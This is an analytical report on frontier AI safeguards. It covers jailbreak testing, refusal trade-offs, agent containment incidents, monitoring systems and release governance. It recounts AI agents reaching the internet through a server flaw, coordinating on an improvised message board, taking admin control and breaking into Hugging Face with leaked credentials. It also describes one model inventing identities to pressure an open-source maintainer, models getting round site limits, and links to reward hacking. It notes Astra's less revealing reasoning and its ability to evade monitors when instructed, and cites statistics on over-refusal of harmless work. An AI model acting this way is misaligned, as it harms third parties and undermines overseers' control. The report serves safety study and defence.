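Cunningham and colleagues measured some of this overlap on about 7,000 exchanges from people's attempts to break the system. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Reading the model's internal activity therefore seems to add information that a second classifier reading the text does not.

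Training the layers separately does not help when they follow the same rule. If OpenAI's policy permits a certain kind of request, the model, the classifiers and the safety reasoner should all let it through. A harmful operation made up of permitted steps could therefore pass every check on individual replies, even when each check works as intended. Only a safeguard that connects the steps, such as account review, has much chance of catching it.

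### How developers test their safeguards

Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking jailbreaks, and GPT‑5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI had attacker models write these jailbreaks and told them to defeat earlier models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. The difference was larger on OpenAI's two sets of biology jailbreaks, where Sol refused 5.8% and 10.3%, and Astra refused 97.3% and 98.2%.

OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers it was trained against. This makes the result more convincing, but the test covers only refusals, without the classifiers.

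OpenAI also ran automated attacks on the model and its safeguards together. One measured portion of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one A100 chip running for almost 23 years, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. The attacking models could see Astra's chain of thought and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. According to OpenAI, the attacking models found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with developing cyberattacks, and the company put countermeasures in place. The amount of computing OpenAI used doesn't show how much effort an attacker would now need.

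The four private red-teaming companies also tried to break the safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, though this doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fell short of them. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock help that the policy forbids. OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability survived. This matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse, and so less useful to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreak methods on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

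SecureBio sent a safeguarded version of Astra some requests that it thought the model should refuse and others that it considered harmless. The test is particularly useful because it measured both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals.

| | GPT‑5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra answered about half as many of the harmful requests as Sol, but it refused nearly five times as many of the harmless ones. Its safeguards improved partly by becoming more cautious, which would not have been clear from a higher refusal rate alone.

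Astra still answered 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse. Some of these answers may have been harmless, since OpenAI reports that SecureBio had earlier observed that answers not counted as refusals vary in risk. The two organisations may also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Even so, the gap between this result and the 0.998 in OpenAI's own test on severe biology requests is a good reason to use both tests.

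### What outside attackers have found

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. By that standard, results are encouraging for the best-defended systems and poor for many others.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so jailbreaks do not always cause the loss of ability that Cunningham and colleagues measured. However, the time an expert needed to break the biology safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

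Protection also varied within a single model. The UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to break one model's biology safeguards but only 10 minutes to break its protection against another kind of misuse. More capable models were hardly any more robust than weaker ones. The institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak that year for the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

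The institute also tested the launch version of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time. According to SC Media, the institute took a few hours to find a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to multi-step actions, but it never got the model to carry out a complete, long attack. The institute called these results interim and warned against using the times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had to adapt its methods during a short test.

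When the institute tested Astra on Zero Energy and in simulated supply-chain attacks, the safeguards against hacking were off, so the evidence on how well those safeguards work comes mainly from OpenAI and the testers it selected.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit research group FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models in July 2026 and estimated how much an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

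| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for hacking alone |

Comparing four models under the same conditions is more informative than a developer comparing its new model with its old one. The prices are for an attacker with little skill, and a determined group could afford $14,000 anyway. FAR.AI also held some attacks back. Others have got further against GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

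The weak results matter even to developers with strong ones, because someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5 next. FAR.AI found that other developers already had defences against every class of weakness it exploited.

When outsiders find a jailbreak, developers and governments need a way to judge how serious it is. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut off access to Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak with only a narrow use. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, and how easy it is to obtain and to turn into an attack. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

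The comparison with existing tools can greatly change a jailbreak's score. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before anyone else could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic had found no jailbreak at the highest level for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026.

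### The price of blocking

Defenders lose the most from strict hacking filters because they use many of the same techniques as attackers. They often build a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. OpenAI found that Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised exercises in which defenders attack their own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The programme therefore removes most of the obstruction for its members, but defenders waiting to join still face it.

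Anthropic says its classifiers for Fable 5 are meant to block work that mainly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware, and allow ordinary security work, such as fixing known flaws. They also block high-risk dual-use work, such as authorised break-in tests, until Anthropic has a better way to tell who is asking. As what Anthropic calls a safety margin, the classifiers also block requests that fall between the blocked and allowed categories and are probably harmless.

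Biologists were affected even more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, Opus 5, so users still got an answer. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, but it still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

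Anthropic estimates that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. Launching sooner instead burdened people whose valuable work is hard to distinguish from preparations for harm. For example, scientists had to isolate toxic parts of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A classifier given only the request can't reliably tell that kind of project from a dangerous one.

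Checking who the user is helps with this problem because it adds information that the text does not contain. Anthropic now offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, and as Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions and is available to people and organisations it has vetted. But vetting favours established institutions over independent researchers and small companies with less paperwork to show, and a criminal who takes over a vetted account gets its access.

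Closer checks also reduce privacy. To recognise an attack spread over several conversations, a developer has to keep records of them, link them to a person and sometimes let staff read them. Some business customers pay for a promise that the developer won't retain their data. OpenAI says its separate monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model is compatible with this promise, and that it therefore can't always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. In one form of access, requests carry no lasting identifier, so that monitoring can't join them into a single record. A careful attacker would prefer these conditions, but most customers who want them have ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or patients' records.

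All these safeguards depend on the developer running the model, so they no longer apply if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. The UK AI Security Institute adds that the developer can't fix a weakness in copies it doesn't control. In one comparison, the institute took about 20 minutes to break an open-weight model's safeguards and five hours to break those of a well-defended closed model.

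A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models and left their other abilities largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further. AISI estimates that hackers already wait only four to seven months for an unprotected alternative to the leading models. Strong filters on the leading models can still give defenders that time to fix software and prepare. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

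## Containing and monitoring models that can act on their own

A model that can run code or use a browser can damage real systems before it is released, during training, testing or use by the company's own engineers. Filters against misuse offer no protection at these stages because they check customers' requests. The model also has the fewest safeguards then, since it may not have finished its safety training, and testers of hacking ability switch off its filters to measure what it could do without them. Established safety practices have fallen behind partly because risks now emerge during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

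Developers use containment to limit what a model can reach, and monitoring to detect when it does something it shouldn't. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic all reported that their models or tests had got past containment, monitoring or both.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its ExploitGym hacking tests in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct access to the internet. The agents could still download software from an internal server that could reach the internet.

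In its technical report, OpenAI traces the incident to May. Some agents in training couldn't finish their tasks because a file was missing, so they left notes on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Investigators traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the server, and investigators then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the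 flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication mattered.

Agents were back on the internet the next day. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, found login credentials that its users had accidentally made public, and broke into parts of its working systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

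Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A new security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents only on 19 July. On 20 July they found that the agents held credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced after its own investigation.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never intended to release. GPT‑5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July and removed the software server from the research environment. The break-in had started on a Saturday, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

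OpenAI believes the monitoring it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the models' reasoning very openly described their attempts to cheat. But OpenAI improved its detection with hindsight, and a lack of alerts was only part of the problem. In June, its staff had received an alert, correctly worked out what was happening and let the run continue. OpenAI is therefore also writing down which behaviours staff must escalate and who has the authority to stop a run.

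### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks that it uses for hacking tests. It gave the agents internet access, since a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, in which agents went beyond their task and targeted real people or organisations.

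In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions. However, it acknowledged that some attempts came close, that human vigilance stopped them, and that no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

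On 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert that data were leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unauthorised actions had begun three days earlier. AISI was not monitoring the agents during the test, and the alert came from its general security system. An agent that had not tried to disguise its traffic might therefore have gone unnoticed for longer.

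Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. However, the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and followed them.

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents never tried to break out of their sandbox. They had no need to, because AISI had left internet access open. Withholding that access would have made a difference here, whereas strengthening the sandbox would not have.

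AISI then recreated the test in simulation to investigate whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

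This complicates monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may find a sincere-looking statement that nobody real is involved and treat the attack as harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model has said it believes it is in a simulation. Their finding also weakens the most charitable reading of Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, that Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised that it was in a simulation.

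AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. According to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI has since tightened internet access, started monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. It resumed most testing around the start of October. The new approach follows the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026).

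### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic reported a milder set of cases in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases were of four kinds: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

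Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside partner, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic stresses that Claude kept to the exercise, never coordinated with other agents and never hid what it had done. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out an attack. The severity of the October cases fits that view, but some of them came from internal use, so a model may also work round a restriction outside a formal test.

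*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic found the four break-ins by searching old transcripts. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

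That result is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of the search method. A search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew beforehand what these four looked like.

| Incident | How the agents reached the internet | What exposed them | Time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Exploited an unknown flaw | Security alert at OpenAI | 11 days after they got back online |
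| AISI's tests | AISI had allowed it | Alert about disguised traffic | About 3 days |
| Anthropic's January incident | Mistake in a partner's set-up | Search of old transcripts | About 7 months |

The delays are partly due to luck, but in all three cases nobody had a monitor that could recognise the agent's behaviour and stop it during the run.

### Why agents went beyond their tasks

The agents in the hacking tests were still trying to complete their assigned exercises. OpenAI thinks that impossible exercises pushed them further. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the discussion. These two effects are hard to separate, because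 an agent with an impossible task has reason to keep working.

AISI's experience supports part of this explanation. In some of its runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. In others, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to succeed within them.

Training may have taught the research model to probe systems outside its tasks. OpenAI reviewed the model's training and found that it did this more as training went on. When the probing worked, the model sometimes earned a reward, which made it more likely to probe again. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a reward in a way the task's designer did not intend.

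Anthropic tested the link by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which it was possible to cheat (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This is better evidence of cause than OpenAI's review, because the researchers changed one thing and compared the results. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in normal training, where flawed environments are a small part of the mix. Still, when Anthropic checked its training environments in the spring, it flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks.

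Some of the remedies take little effort. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution and to state limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because a model that finds a working connection may take the second as a sign that nothing around it is real. This fits AISI's later simulations with Astra, in which attacks became rare when the instructions were clearer.

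### OpenAI's revised system, step by step

OpenAI has rebuilt its containment and monitoring because models can ignore clear instructions. The new arrangement covers, for example, an Astra agent working on a hacking test inside the company. OpenAI described the arrangement in August, and its technical report adds some details.

1. The agent runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the code away from the real machine underneath. OpenAI applies the same rule to other software that an agent's output might compromise.
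2. Two separate sets of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines, restrict what the agent can contact. OpenAI wants both to hold even if the agent takes over a supporting service, as agents did in July.
3. Activation classifiers run at every token the model produces.
4. If they detect something worrying, automated investigators with more computing power examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for signs such as data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
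5. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern.
6. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step requires OpenAI's staff to have a good reason to let a suspicious run continue. In June, they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule still depends on people following it, and the research team, whose work a pause would interrupt, helps make the decision. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

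The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. Anthropic's newest filter against misuse adds only about 1%. A misuse filter has to decide whether a piece of text is harmful, while a monitor for misalignment may have to follow hours of work and determine whether the agent had permission for what it did. The final stage also has to be accurate, because a false alarm there takes up three teams' time and may halt an experiment.

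OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes new offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI has resumed frontier training with stronger defences. It makes sense to find these weaknesses in a friendly test first, but a later and more capable model may find a way out that its predecessors missed.

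### Where OpenAI's system can fail

An hour is short compared with the 11 days OpenAI took in July, but the agents did some of their damage in less than an hour. On 11 July, agents posted working credentials for others to use only 26 minutes after secrets first leaked from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's 30-minute target also starts when its system detects a problem, which may be some time after the agent has acted. The monitoring runs alongside the agent's work and does not hold up each action for approval, so an agent can do harm before OpenAI responds.

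OpenAI's claim of more than a day's warning in July doesn't contradict this. The agents spent days probing the server and collecting credentials before the break-in, and a monitor could have caught them at that stage. An alert within the hour is useful against an attack that needs long, visible preparation, but it would do little against an agent that could delete important data with a single command. To prevent that, OpenAI has to rely on the sandbox and restricted permissions.

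Monitoring can cover nearly all of one kind of work and still leave a company exposed elsewhere. OpenAI was already monitoring its internal coding agents before the Hugging Face breach, and IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% of that traffic escaped the monitor. But OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on coding, and the breach came from a research test.

In August, OpenAI began requiring the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every internal use with tools. Its technical report still describes full coverage of tool-using work as a goal.

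Whether customers' use is monitored depends on the product and how they use it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that misalignment monitoring applies to all external use of Astra with tools. The commitment doesn't cover conversations without tools, which is reasonable because a model that can only write text has far fewer ways to act on its own. The form of access in which requests carry no lasting identifier is a more serious gap.

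### Anthropic's approach: blocking some actions and recording the rest

To respond faster during its riskiest tests, Anthropic introduced a classifier in August that detects when a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in its higher-risk training environments.

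Blocking prevents the harm that the classifier recognises. However, the classifier has to decide quickly from the evidence so far, and a series of actions may look harmful only once it is complete. Anthropic's blocking classifier also looks for a short list of behaviours, while OpenAI's investigators look for a much wider range. The two methods suit different dangers, and a developer could use both. OpenAI already does so in Codex, its coding product, where customers can have a second model review actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. OpenAI tested this reviewer on records of the July breach and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

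Anthropic also has a broader plan to log all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse the records. A complete record would not stop an action in progress, but it would have helped with the January incident, which went unnoticed for months because nobody had searched the right transcripts.

By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal work by frontier agents. It was also using automated review for changes to infrastructure code, and was still building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally checked only a sample of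 transcripts afterwards.

Better records help only if people take them seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI made a similar mistake in June.

### Astra's less informative reasoning

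Much of this monitoring relies on models writing down their reasoning. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and it found that Astra's was lower than GPT‑5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

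Developers can make this problem worse by accident. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals a bad plan, the model may learn to stop making such plans or just to stop writing them down, and the two look the same from the outside. Anthropic discovered in the spring that software errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the chain of thought, and spent about a month rebuilding the system. It also adapted its training classifier to give models less incentive to evade it. OpenAI's overview gives no cause for Astra's decline, so penalising reasoning in this way is only one possible explanation.

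OpenAI released Astra anyway, for several reasons. Most of the evidence of evasion came from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade. In ordinary alignment tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI regards good alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer, which it extended to customers' use of tools. It also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that can't hide its reasoning must reason visibly on harder tasks.

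The first reason is sound, though limited, because the ability to hide something doesn't imply an inclination to do so. The inference about easy tasks is weaker because AISI's mathematics tests showed that Astra can solve much longer problems than Sol without written reasoning.

OpenAI's claim of better alignment is the most important reason and the hardest to assess. Part of the evidence is that a monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding tasks. But the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour if Astra's reasoning reveals less. Suppose both models misbehave equally often, and the monitor catches 80% of Sol's cases but only 40% of Astra's. Astra would then be flagged half as often without being any better aligned. Nothing suggests that the drop was that large, and a monitor that also examines actions will catch much of what the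 reasoning leaves out. Still, the comparison requires an estimate of how many cases the monitor misses for each model. In AISI's simulations, which judged Astra by its actions, it attacked outside its assignment more often than Sol did.

OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Containment doesn't depend on it, because a sandbox restricts a model in the same way whatever the model writes. A fall in monitorability therefore strengthens the case for strict isolation during testing. Isolation helps much less after release, because customers want agents that can reach their email, files and accounts.

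## Who decides, and on what evidence

Tests, filters and monitors produce evidence, but people have to judge whether a risk is worth taking. When Heron is ready, people at the company have to decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta divide this work in broadly similar ways. Specialists write up the evidence, colleagues challenge it, senior staff give advice, an executive or a committee decides, and a board oversees the result. The companies differ mainly in how much power they give to anyone besides the people who run them.

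### From test results to a decision

OpenAI staff first write a Capabilities Report, which contains Heron's scores on the automated tests and anything that should affect how readers interpret them, such as a faulty test. The Safety Advisory Group can conclude that Heron has or hasn't crossed a capability threshold, or ask for slower and deeper testing.

If Heron has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways Heron could lead to severe harm and the safeguards meant to prevent each one. It also covers how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the information is weak. The group can then ask for more evidence, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants any further demands to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That discourages pointless delay, but it also puts some pressure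 on the group to ask for less.

OpenAI has a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The legal framework also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the company's own framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

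Anthropic puts its main analysis in a Risk Report, which can cover several models at once. Its specialists draft the report, then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. They usually consult trusted outsiders too. The report and this feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. After they approve the report, the internal feedback also goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a separate body that elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock.

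A useful rule is to pass on objections to decision-makers along with the finished report. In January 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather. Their managers reversed the advice, and the shuttle broke apart after launch, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known about the engineers' original advice.

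Anthropic's Risk Report also has to explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the risks, and describe any important departures from the safeguards in the previous report. A model released between reports may not go through the full procedure, but the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the relevant decisions. If Anthropic starts using one of its riskier models internally between reports, the next report must consider whether that decision still looks reasonable.

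### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the final decision belongs to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and leadership may decide without it. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster" a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board doesn't have to approve each release in advance, so its power depends on learning about a problem and acting in time. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework may change these arrangements.

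At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. This appears to give the officer a veto, but the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. In ordinary cases, the company only has to tell the board and the Trust about the decision. The board may still be able to intervene through its general authority over the company.

Google DeepMind has published less about who decides. Its framework requires an "appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk before external release or high-risk internal use, but doesn't identify that function. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names a Launch Review forum that approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on longer-term risks. Neither document lists the forum's members or explains how they settle a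 disagreement. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

Meta's framework is ambiguous about who can approve a release. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk to do so, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, and so could pressure a Director who is cautious about a release. Meta's board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no specific power to reverse a release.

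| Company | Can only advise | Decides | The board's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | A committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic | Internal reviewers and, usually, trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Learns of the decision afterwards, except in the case below |
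| Google DeepMind | AGI Futures Council, on long-term questions | Launch Review forum | Some Alphabet directors sit on the council |
| Meta | Research, product and other reviewers | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | General oversight of compliance |

### When rivals' models are part of the argument

Suppose a competitor has already released a model as dangerous as Heron with almost no safeguards. Heron's developer could argue that releasing Heron adds little risk, since attackers would otherwise use the competitor's model. The argument can be correct for one release, but if every developer relies on it, each can justify its own release by pointing to the others while the total risk stays high.

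If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. A weakness of this rule is that the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role". If the two executives decide this, they can affect whether they need anyone else's approval.

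OpenAI can lower its requirements when a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind treats competitors' models as one of several ordinary factors in judging the remaining risk, and its framework requires no additional approval. Of the three companies, Anthropic has the strictest rule about who must agree, and OpenAI has the clearest rule about how far a company may lower its requirements.

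### How a safety case works

A Safeguards Report could list dozens of protections without explaining why they are enough. A safety case has to make that connection.

Suppose Heron can help a novice make a known biological weapon. The main claim of its safety case might be that public release will not make such an attack significantly more likely. The argument is that a novice would need detailed help many times, and that Heron's safeguards would prevent anyone dangerous from getting that help. In the invented example below, the first three supporting claims are based on types of claims that OpenAI uses for misuse.

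| Supporting claim | Why it matters | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users can't get the dangerous help | A novice can't proceed without it | Skilled testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | A more skilled group finds one |
| Monitoring catches persistent attackers in time | One answer is not enough to make a weapon | Staff banned test accounts before they had collected full instructions | An attacker spreads the requests over many accounts |
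| People with wider access are trustworthy | They can get answers that others can't | Identity checks and confirmation from employers | A thief takes over a vetted account |
| There is no other route to the harm | Safeguards are useless if attackers can go round them | Expert workshops and tests of the company's security | Someone steals the model's weights |

Writing down the doubts helps reviewers find assumptions that a single summary figure would hide. Suppose the monitors catch only 30% of dangerous requests, but an attacker needs 20 answers. If each request has a separate 30% chance of detection, the chance that all 20 get through is

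0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

Suppose a monitor detects 30% of harmful requests and an attacker needs answers to 20 of them. If each request has an independent chance of being detected, the attacker's chance of getting all 20 answers is less than one in a thousand. If the attacker's disguise either fools the monitor every time or never does, the chance is 70%. A test that measured only the detection rate could not distinguish these cases, so it could not support a claim that monitoring is a strong protection. The developer would have to test whole campaigns by attackers who learn and repeat what works.

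The last supporting claim is usually the hardest to defend, because reviewers have to consider routes that nobody has thought of. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a software server. A safety case could have described the sandbox accurately and still missed that route.

Some doubts become relevant only after release, such as when someone publishes a new jailbreak or the company gives the model new tools. Google DeepMind therefore sends important changes to a safety case back to the governance function for review. This makes the safety case more useful than a certificate issued at launch, as long as someone checks whether its assumptions still hold.

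### Expertise and commercial interest

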